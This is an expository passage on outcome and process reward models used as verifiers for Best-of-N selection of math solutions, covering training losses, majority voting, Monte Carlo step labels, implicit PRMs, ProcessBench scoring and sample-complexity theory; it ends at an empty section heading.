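# Process and outcome reward models: do their abilities go together, and when do step scores help Best-of-N selection?

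## What are outcome and process reward models, and how do they pick an answer?

Outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) are neural networks that score solutions from a language model. An ORM gives one score to a complete solution and learns from labels that record whether the final answer was right. A PRM scores each step and learns from labels for the steps. Researchers use both as verifiers. A language model writes several solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Most of this work concerns mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with a key and solutions divide easily into steps.

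A language model writes text by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on the same problem can use different reasoning and reach different answers. The model that writes the solutions is called the generator, or in many papers the policy. Sampling N solutions makes it more likely that at least one is right, but the user wants a single answer, and the system has to choose it without knowing which solutions are right.

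The current form of trained verifier goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, their new set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. They labelled each solution by its final answer alone and trained a second model to predict the label. When this second model ranked 100 new solutions per test problem, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a verifier.

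### Inputs, outputs and training losses

The input to an ORM is a problem together with a whole solution. The output is a number r between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the solution's final answer is right. To build the training set, researchers sample solutions from a generator and check each final answer against the key, setting y = 1 for a match and y = 0 otherwise. The usual training loss is binary cross-entropy:

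$$L_{\text{ORM}} = -\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right]$$

One of the two terms is always zero. For a solution with y = 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 (with natural logarithms), so confident mistakes dominate the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula in this form. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) omits the leading minus sign, which is needed if the formula is to be minimised. Cross-entropy is conventional, but an ORM can use another loss. Cobbe and colleagues used mean squared error and reported that switching to cross-entropy had a negligible effect.

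Outcome labels are easy to produce, since they need only an answer key, but they contain a systematic error. A solution that reaches the right final answer through at least one wrong step gets y = 1, the same label as a sound solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, call these cases false positives and accept them as a limit of automatic grading.

For a PRM, the solution arrives as a sequence of steps, often split at line breaks. The model outputs a score $r_t$ for each step t, based on the problem and the steps up to and including t, and one pass over the solution yields all the scores. Each step in the training data has a label $z_t$, equal to 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not. The labels come from human annotators, from another language model, or from completing the solution several times from that step and counting right answers. Lee,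 Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the loss for one solution of T steps as

$$L_{\text{PRM}} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'}\left[\,z_t \log r_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

where T′ is the position of the first wrong step, or T if every step is correct. Training thus ignores everything after the first mistake.

Researchers stop labeling at the first mistake for several reasons. If a step computes x = 2 when the true value is 3, later steps may follow valid algebra from the wrong value, and whether to call them correct is debatable, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProcessBench*. Lightman and colleagues also wanted a fair comparison between step labels and outcome labels. When step labels stop at the first mistake, both kinds show whether a solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location.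 Stopping also limits the work of annotation, because a person who checks a solution without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) departs from this convention. It labels every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, so each label records whether the solution is still sound at that point. The difference matters when reading individual step scores. A PRM trained on these labels should give low scores from the mistake to the end. A PRM trained with the truncated loss has had no labels for steps that follow an error, so its scores for those steps have little basis.

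### From scores to one answer

Best-of-N selection returns the solution with the highest verifier score. With candidates $s_1, \dots, s_N$ for a problem p and a verifier f, the rule is

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} f(p, s_i)$$

An ORM supplies f directly. A PRM supplies a score for each step, and an aggregation rule has to combine these into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest.

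Majority voting needs no verifier at all. It groups the solutions by final answer and returns the answer with the most members:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution i, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* and called it self-consistency. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones lead to many different answers. With 40 samples per problem from PaLM-540B, a large Google model, voting raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method works only where a program can tell that two answers are the same, which excludes essays and most proofs.

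Score-weighted voting combines the two ideas. Each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its verifier score:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)\, f(p, s_i)$$

All these selectors share a ceiling. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions has the right final answer, and no method that only picks from the N can exceed it. To estimate pass@k from a larger pool of N samples, of which C are right, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, average the quantity

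$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

over problems. The fraction is the probability that k draws from the pool miss every right solution. Their results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, show how far selection can fall short of the ceiling. On MATH, a set of competition problems, pass@N rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their voting or reward-model selectors was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

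### Why a verifier has to beat the vote

Majority voting needs only the sampled solutions, so a verifier is worth training and running only if it beats voting. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem on seven benchmarks. Voting averaged 66.2%, and pass@8, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the eight, averaged 74.7%. A perfect verifier could therefore have gained 8.5 points over voting. The first three PRMs the team trained did worse than voting, scoring between 64.4% and 65.5%.

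Voting has a limit that more samples cannot remove. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *Inference Scaling Laws* that, as N grows, its accuracy converges exponentially fast to the share of problems on which the right answer is the generator's most probable answer. If the generator reaches a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, a larger sample only makes voting more likely to choose a wrong answer.

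Their companion theorem covers score-weighted voting. If π(a) is the probability that the generator ends in answer a, and m(a) is the average score of solutions that end there, then with many samples the weighted vote returns the answer with the largest product π(a)·m(a). When the right answer has probability 0.3 and the leading wrong answer 0.5, the weighted vote can pick the right answer only if its average score is more than 5/3 of the wrong answer's. Wu and colleagues remark informally that any reward model "better than random" raises the limit. That holds if, on every problem, the right answer has a higher average score than each of its rivals. A verifier that is good on average but overrates one popular mistake can still make the weighted vote fail on problems that the plain vote would have got right. Best-of-N uses only the top score, so a single overrated solution is enough to make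 it choose a wrong answer.

A verifier can therefore improve on majority voting when the right answer is among the candidates but is not the most common one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports results that fit this account. The comparison used 32 samples per problem and excluded problems whose samples were all right or all wrong, since the choice of selector can't change the result there. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, selection error was 24.7% with majority voting and 3.1% with a learned scorer. On problems where most samples were right, voting was already nearly perfect and the scorer did not improve on it.

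A fair test also gives every method the same samples, so that differences between methods cannot come from one getting better samples than another. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), every method uses the same four solutions per problem, with the four-sample vote as the baseline and pass@4 as the oracle.

### Four candidate solutions

This invented example shows how the selectors can pick different answers. The problem is: "A 64-litre tank holds 16 litres of water, and a pump adds half a tank. What fraction of the tank is now full?" The correct answer is 3/4. The generator writes four three-step solutions.

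| Candidate | Steps | PRM step scores | Lowest step score | ORM score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16/64 = 1/4; half a tank is 1/2; 1/4 + 1/2 = 2/6 = 1/3 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1/3 |
| B | Half a tank is 1/2; 16/64 = 1/4; 1/2 + 1/4 = 2/6 = 1/3 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1/3 |
| C | Cross out the 6 in 16/64 to get 1/4; half a tank is 2/4; 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 | 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 3/4 |
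| D | Half a tank is 32 litres; 16 + 32 = 48 litres; 48/64 = 2/3 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 2/3 |

Majority voting returns 1/3, because A and B add fractions in the same mistaken way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes voting as a weak verifier, built from the generator's own distribution, that can fail when many samples share a misconception.

The ORM selects C, which reaches the right answer by a flawed method. Crossing out a shared digit happens to give the right value for 16/64, but it is not a valid operation. It would wrongly turn 26/64 into 2/4.

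When the PRM ranks solutions by their lowest step score, it selects D and returns 2/3. Multiplying the step scores gives the same choice. The low score for the first step of C is accurate. The wrong choice comes from the score of 0.60 for the last step of D, where 48/64 should simplify to 3/4. If that step had scored 0.10, the PRM would have selected C, whose lowest score is only 0.20, and its choice would have counted as fully correct even though it had marked that solution as faulty. This is possible because Best-of-N compares candidates only with one another and sets no minimum score.

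Score-weighted voting doesn't change either verifier's result here. With ORM scores, 3/4 has a total of 0.85, against 0.55 for 2/3 and 0.35 for 1/3. With the lowest step scores, 2/3 has a total of 0.60, against 0.25 for 1/3 and 0.20 for 3/4. The problem counts as solved under pass@4, and its estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Both results depend entirely on C. Every candidate contains a wrong step, so even a PRM with perfect step scores could not select a sound solution.

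### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Papers on verifiers report several kinds of accuracy, and a claim that a model is "good at verification" may refer to any of them.

| Quantity | Input | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Solving accuracy | The problem alone | The model's own solution ends in the right answer |
| Outcome verification | The problem and one solution | The verdict on the final answer is correct |
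| Step-error detection | The problem and one solution, divided into steps | The output is the first wrong step, or "none" if there is none |
| Selection accuracy with an ORM | The problem and N solutions, each with one score | The top-scored solution has the right final answer |
| Selection accuracy with a PRM | The problem and N solutions, each with aggregated step scores | The top-scored solution has the right final answer |

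A strong model used as a verifier may solve the problem itself and then pick a candidate that matches its answer, instead of judging the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, notes that beating the majority vote does not show which of the two a verifier did. Of the five verifiers tested, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidates.

A verifier can also be accurate at outcome verification but useless for selection. Suppose half the problems in a set are easy, with 90% of samples right, and half are hard, with 10% right. A verifier that detects only a problem's difficulty could give 0.9 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.1 to every solution of a hard one. With a cut-off at 0.5, its verdicts on final answers would be correct 90% of the time, but it could not help choose among the candidates for a given problem because they would all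 tie. Selection accuracy depends on the order of scores within a problem, on N, and on the generator that supplied the candidates.

In the tank example, the ORM and the PRM each score three out of four at their own task, but Best-of-N gives the right answer with the ORM and a wrong one with the PRM. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ORM judges the final answers of A, B and C correctly and D's incorrectly. The PRM locates the first wrong step in A, B and C but misses the one in D.

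### How ProcessBench scores step-error detection

Most PRM papers test step-error detection on ProcessBench, a benchmark from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and the harder competition sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest wrong step in each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only when three annotators agreed within five attempts, and they discarded the rest, about 30%. The model being tested must output the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct.

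A PRM scores each step, so the evaluation needs a threshold to turn those scores into the index of the predicted error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a common threshold of 0.5. The first step that scores below it is the predicted error, and a solution with no such step counts as fully correct. For two PRMs with scores on a different scale, Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold by choosing the value that gave the best result on the GSM8K part.

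The benchmark then computes one accuracy on the solutions with an error, where only the exact location counts, and another on the solutions without one. The final score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{error}} \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{error}} + \text{acc}_{\text{correct}}}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot do well by giving the same verdict every time. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, prompted to act as a critic on the GSM8K part, hardly ever reported an error, so it was correct on 100.0% of the error-free solutions but only 7.7% of the erroneous ones. The ordinary average of these scores is 53.9, but the model's F1 is 14.3. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It was correct on 42.5% of the erroneous solutions and 7.8% of the error-free ones, and its F1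 was 13.1.

"Erroneous" in ProcessBench means that a step is wrong, whatever the final answer. Among solutions with a right final answer, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% (259 of 500) on Omni-MATH. The generators were open models from 2024, and the rates for current ones may differ, but the rate rose with difficulty for every generator in the set. When a solution has a right answer but a wrong step, a step-error detector should locate a mistake, while an outcome verifier should judge the answer right.

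## Can a model trained only on final answers learn to judge steps?

A model trained only on final-answer labels can learn to judge steps to a considerable extent, because a mistake usually lowers the chance of reaching the right answer. An ORM trained on unfinished solutions learns to estimate this chance, and its score tends to fall where a solution goes wrong. But estimating this chance is different from judging whether a step is correct. Many PRMs share this limitation because their step labels also come from final answers.

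### Where step labels come from

Human annotation is the most direct source of labels for whether a step is correct. Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, which has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Such labels are expensive, and few groups have collected them at this scale.

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues) replaced the annotators with sampling. To label a step, a language model (the completer) continues the solution from that point several times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the share of completions that reach it. Both are called Monte Carlo labels and require only an answer key and computing time. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*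 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the computing time is considerable. For example, a ten-step solution with eight completions per step needs 80 extra samples.

A strong language model can also read a solution and mark each step itself. This takes less compute than sampling dozens of completions, but the judge's mistakes go into the training data. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, placed the first mistake at the same step. This left about 40% of the data. The filter removes many solutions in which a wrong step still leads to the right answer, or a correct step leads only to wrong answers.

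### How a Monte Carlo label can be wrong

The tank problem from the previous section, whose answer is 16/64 + 1/2 = 3/4, shows both kinds of error. Suppose the completer often adds fractions by adding their numerators and denominators, unless the denominators already match. It completes two unfinished solutions eight times each, with these invented results:

| Steps so far | Is the last step valid? | Right answers out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label |
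|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross out the 6 in 16/64 to get 1/4 | No | 3 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Half a tank is 1/2; 16/64 = 1/4 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invalid crossing-out happens to give the right value. Some completions from there write half a tank as 2/4 and add correctly, so the step gets a hard label of 1. In the other solution, both steps are correct, but the fractions now have different denominators and all eight completions add them wrongly, so the valid step gets a label of 0.

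More completions do not solve the problem. If each completion has probability v of reaching the right answer, the chance that a hard label based on n completions equals 1 is

$$P(\text{hard label} = 1) = 1 - (1-v)^n$$

For a valid step with v = 0.10, eight completions all fail 43% of the time, but 64 completions almost never all fail. For a wrong step from which the completer recovers 5% of the time, the chance that the hard label is 1 rises from 34% with eight completions to 96% with 64. More sampling therefore makes the hard label more accurate for the valid step and less accurate for the wrong one. It doesn't change the average soft label, which is v for any n, but v is still low for the valid step and above zero for the wrong one.

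A stronger completer has a similar effect. It finishes more of the sound solutions correctly, and it also recovers from more mistakes.

### Correctness, value and advantage

These errors arise because the label measures something other than correctness. A step is correct if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whoever continues the solution. The value of an unfinished solution is the probability that a particular generator will complete it with the right answer:

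$$v_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{problem, steps } 1,\dots,t)$$

Before the first step, $v_0$ is the generator's chance of solving the problem. After the last step, nothing remains to complete, so $v_T$ is the outcome label, 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues describe Monte Carlo estimation as suited to a value model, which predicts future success, whereas a PRM should assess the current step.

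A third quantity is the change in value that a step causes, called its advantage:

$$A_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$$

Yuan and colleagues note that Lightman and colleagues used correctness as the step reward, Wang and colleagues used value, and their own method uses advantage. All three are called process rewards. Suppose the generator solves the tank problem a quarter of the time. If the share in the table is accurate, the invalid crossing-out raises the value from 0.25 to 0.375, so it has a positive advantage. A correct step can have a negative advantage if it leads the generator towards a calculation it handles badly.

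### Why an outcome model estimates value

To train an ORM on unfinished solutions, researchers cut each sampled solution after every step and give every piece the label of the final answer. A sound first step in a solution that later fails thus gets y = 0. This looks like severe mislabeling, but averaging corrects for it. Let x be an unfinished solution, v its value, and f the model's score for it. The expected squared error is

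$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f-y)^2 \mid x\right] = (f-v)^2 + v(1-v)$$

The second term does not depend on the model, so the error is smallest when f = v. Expected cross-entropy, −v log f − (1−v) log(1−f), is also smallest there, because its derivative is zero only at f = v. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) states the squared-error case as a theorem. An optimally trained outcome model therefore gives each unfinished solution a score that approximates its probability of ending in the right answer.

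A PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels also has v as its target at x, provided that the completer is the generator that wrote the training solutions. The two methods differ mainly in noise. One outcome label has variance v(1−v), and the mean of eight completions has an eighth of that. An ORM has to make up the difference by generalising across many similar unfinished solutions, since it rarely sees the same one twice. Hard labels from n completions raise the PRM's target to 1 − (1−v)^n. An ORM trained only on complete solutions is not guaranteed to estimate v, because an unfinished solution is unlike anything in its training data. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, trained their verifier to make a prediction after every token.

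Lu and colleagues turned the theorem into a labeling method. They trained an outcome model on unfinished solutions and computed the relative change in its score from one step to the next:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1} - f_t}{f_t}$$

A relative change in value at or below a threshold, such as −0.5, counts as an error, and everything after it counts as wrong too. For example, a fall from 0.80 to 0.36 is a change of −0.55, so it would mark a mistake. The method was tested on calculation errors, meaning equations whose two sides have different values. With a threshold of −0.5, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90. With −0.9, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.80. Calculation errors are a favorable test, however, because a wrong number usually leads to a wrong answer, so the value usually falls where the mistake occurs.

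Uesato and colleagues found something similar on GSM8K in 2022. Their ORM's predictions at each step agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on 77% of the time. The team suspected that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally.

The theorem suggests a further reason. Suppose an unfinished solution is sound so far and has a value of 0.7. An accurate outcome model predicts success, which matches the step label, but 30% of the outcome labels for such solutions are 0 because of later mistakes. A good value estimate would therefore agree more with step labels than with outcome labels on problems where mistakes usually ruin the answer, such as those in GSM8K. On competition sets such as Omni-MATH, many solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, so the 85% figure may not carry over.

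### The implicit PRM

A different way to obtain step scores from outcome labels is to change the form of the ORM. Yuan and colleagues define the score of a solution y through two language models: a trained model π and a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the same model before training. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the solution, times a constant β:

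$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. No step labels enter, but step scores follow from the arithmetic. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive parts, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per step:

$$r(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

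Each term $r_t$ serves as the reward for step t. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the first t terms. Yuan and colleagues prove that

$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all ways in which the reference model could complete the solution after step t. The proof is short. For a complete solution, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the probability ratio of the whole text, which is the ratio for the first t steps times the ratio for the rest. Averaged over the reference model's completions, the ratio for the rest equals 1, because the probabilities that π gives to all completions sum to 1. The ratio for the first t steps remains, and β times its logarithm is $q_t$.

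So $q_t$ acts as a value and $r_t$ as an advantage. The average is exponential. As β grows, it approaches the ordinary mean, which is analogous to a soft Monte Carlo label. As β approaches zero, it approaches the maximum, which is analogous to a hard label. Yuan and colleagues argue that a quantity between these extremes could be more accurate than either.

However, the identity holds for any pair of language models, including an untrained π. It guarantees that the step rewards are consistent with the model's own score for the whole solution, but experiments are needed to show whether that score is accurate and whether low rewards coincide with mistakes.

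In the main experiment, the team trained all its scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems. These included retrained versions of AutoPSV and a Monte Carlo PRM in the style of *Math-Shepherd*. Each scorer ranked solutions to MATH problems by their lowest step reward. The figures below show how often, in percent, each scorer selected a correct solution from 64 candidates, for three generators. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of a right and a wrong solution.

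| Scorer | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, by likelihood | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 47.2 |
| AutoPSV | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| Monte Carlo PRM | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 49.5 |
| Implicit PRM, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 49.4 |
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 52.7 |

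The DPO version outperformed the Monte Carlo PRM for all three generators, and the cross-entropy version matched that PRM on average. Outcome labels were therefore enough to match or outperform a PRM trained on Monte Carlo step labels. A second round of training on such step labels brought no improvement, though Yuan and colleagues warn that label noise or their choice of algorithm could explain this.

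The untrained model in the table is plain Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no verifier training. It ranks solutions by the probability it assigns to their steps, and this achieves a large part of the gain over a single sample. With the 70B generator, it outperformed the Monte Carlo PRM. Best-of-64 accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how much a scorer has learned about steps. The cross-entropy version beat majority voting only when its scores were used to weight the votes.

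The reported 38.8-fold reduction is in the floating-point operations needed to collect data and train the cross-entropy version, compared with the Monte Carlo PRM. Most of it comes from not generating completions at every step. At inference, however, an implicit PRM needs more compute because it runs two models on each candidate. Best-of-N with an ordinary PRM took between 67% and 91% of the total compute it took with an implicit one. Dropping the reference model at inference removed this extra compute with little or no loss of accuracy in the DPO version.

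### Outcome training for a verifier that writes out its check

The models described so far are discriminative, meaning they output scores without written reasoning. Those trained on outcomes do poorly on direct tests of step-error detection. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained AutoPSV and the implicit PRM from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, using 197,000 outcome-labeled solutions. The two retrained models reached F1 scores of 45.3 and 41.5 on ProcessBench. The original Qwen model scored 63.8 without further training when prompted to check the steps. The retrained models may have scored lower partly because a low value estimate can mean either a mistake or a correct step on a hard problem.

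Fan and colleagues then used outcome labels to train a generative verifier. Their method, TIPS, prompts a language model to reason about a solution in writing, label each step as valid or invalid, and give a verdict on the outcome. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The verifier writes several responses for each solution, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely, including their reasoning and step labels. So if checking steps carefully makes verdicts more accurate, training also strengthens the checking.

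With 3,200 outcome-labeled solutions, this raised the instruct model's F1 from 63.8 to 77.7. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which produces longer reasoning, improved from 60.3 to 85.2 and overtook every trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. When the instruct model output only labels, without written reasoning, its F1 rose by just 0.7 points in the first pass through the data, compared with 13.9 with reasoning. The final answers supplied the training signal, but the models already had most of the skill of checking steps. They had been through extensive earlier training, so the result shows that outcome labels can sharpen an existing skill but leaves open whether they could create it.

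Fan and colleagues also derive a condition for the transfer. Let R be the model's internal representation before it reasons, Z its written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and $P_e$ the error rate of the verdicts. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\geq\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning adds about the step labels. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the remaining verdict errors, and the third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if all step labels were known. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before any reasoning (1 bit), verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the third term is 0.2 bits. The reasoning must then add at least 0.33 bits of information about the step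 labels.

The bound becomes useless if the model can guess the outcome without reasoning, or if right answers often follow from wrong steps. It also concerns information in the reasoning and does not guarantee that the printed step labels are accurate. A failure of this kind appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, whose outcome accuracy improved quickly during training while its ProcessBench F1 peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest that it learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly locating the mistake. A version trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures.

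TIPS training had a far smaller effect on selection than on error detection. With eight candidates to choose from, the thinking model's score rose from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Are outcome labels harder to learn from in theory?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner needs only modestly more data when each label covers a whole solution instead of a single step. Their setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries to find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each attempt has H steps, where H is called the horizon. The data include the reward for every step under process supervision, but only the total reward under outcome supervision.

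The proof converts totals into step rewards. The learner considers a set 𝓡 of possible reward functions and picks the one whose step rewards, added up over each recorded attempt, best fit the totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated performance of any policy is then at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}}$$

where |𝓓| is the number of recorded attempts. The constant C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the recorded data do. For a fixed error, the data requirement grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. That is a polynomial increase. Earlier analyses compared probabilities of whole attempts, and that comparison can produce an exponential one.

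The result assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is in 𝓡, and that coverage is good. Good coverage is hard to satisfy for language models. Suppose a policy is 1.5 times as likely as the data to take each of 20 steps. If different attempts pass through the same situations, C can stay at 1.5. In a written solution, the situation is the entire text so far, so the factors multiply to 1.5^20, or about 3,300, by the last step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that generate text token by token, their coverage measure essentially reduces to the one for whole attempts. The guarantee then becomes weak, though standard guarantees for process supervision depend on the same constant.

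"Process supervision" also has a special meaning in this theorem, because the step rewards must add up to the outcome and labels for step correctness generally do not. If the outcome is whether the final answer is right, one valid set of step rewards gives 0 to every step except the last. Outcome data cannot rule out other sets with the same total, such as one that moves some reward from a step to the one before it. The theorem guarantees good estimates of total reward, but not that the recovered step rewards would locate a mistake. It also does not show whether human correctness labels contain useful extra information.

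In the same paper, Jia and colleagues analyse step rewards estimated from completions. They prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as a process reward, because a policy that maximises the sum of advantages also maximises the original reward. They also show that using values in the same way can fail, by constructing a case in which the policy that maximises summed values falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum reward. This can happen because summing values rewards a promising position again at every step, whereas summing advantages counts each improvement once.

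For selection, this has a simple consequence. Added up over a finished solution, the advantages cancel except at the ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t = v_T - v_0$$

All candidates for a problem share the same $v_0$, so ranking them by summed advantages is the same as ranking them by the outcome score $v_T$. The same is true of the implicit PRM, because its step rewards sum to its score for the whole solution. In both cases, using the step rewards can select a different candidate than the outcome score only if they are aggregated another way, such as by taking the lowest step reward, as Yuan and colleagues did.

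### A claimed advantage that grows with length

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reaches the opposite conclusion. Guo considers a learner that receives labeled solutions of n steps and must produce a verifier. The thesis states that outcome supervision needs on the order of n / ln n times as many examples as process supervision, where n / ln n is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The result requires "chain non-redundancy", which means that the class of generators includes two that give the same distribution of final answers but differ in their intermediate steps. Most practical classes of language models would satisfy this condition.

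The argument is that an outcome-trained learner has to search n possible locations for a hidden mistake, while step labels reveal it. This is plausible, but the printed bounds do not yield the stated factor. For T training examples and a constant d that measures the complexity of the class, they are

$$\text{error}_{\text{process}} \leq \frac{d\,n \ln(T/n)}{T}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{outcome}} \geq \frac{d\,n \ln T}{T}$$

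Both are proportional to n, so n largely cancels in their ratio, which is about 1.5 with 20 steps and 10,000 examples. The longer proof in the appendix gives a different factor, T / ln T, which depends on the number of examples instead of the number of steps. Just before that, it gives sample requirements in which process supervision needs more samples. The separation is better treated as a conjecture.

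Guo also reports that on MATH, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps, outcome supervision needed 4.8 times as many examples as process supervision to reach the same verifier error. This is close to the 5.4 that the formula predicts before any correction for label noise. The result is evidence that step labels reduce the number of examples needed, but testing whether the ratio grows with solution length would require the same measurement at several lengths.

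The separation, even if correct, does not conflict with the theorem of Jia and colleagues. Their theorem allows a polynomial gap, and a factor of n / ln n is smaller than n. The two results also concern different tasks, since one learner produces a policy from rewards and the other produces a verifier from labels. Guo also says the results are compatible.

Related theory suggests that no single factor will apply everywhere. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies how models learn to generate reasoning, not verify it. It proves that, for a broad family of binary generators (those with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity), a learner who sees every intermediate step doesn't need more examples as the reasoning gets longer. It also describes classes that are trivial to learn from final outputs alone at every even length, but impossible to learn at every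 odd length, even with the intermediate steps.

What a label records can matter more than how many labels each solution has. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) analyses a verifier that accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier consistent with the training data would accept it. If the candidates include a perfect verifier, this one never accepts faulty reasoning. Training it takes only one label per solution, but that label must record whether the reasoning is valid, which a correct final answer does not establish.

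These results all concern how much data a learner needs, and none compares selection accuracy. With unlimited data and a sufficiently capable model, an ORM's score would equal the true probability that a solution's final answer is right, and no other scoring method would select right answers more often. Step labels can therefore raise selection accuracy only where outcome training falls short of this ideal, for example when data are scarce or the candidates differ from the training solutions. If the goal is instead to select sound reasoning, even a perfect ORM would not distinguish a sound solution from a flawed one with the right answer.

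## What did the first direct comparisons find?

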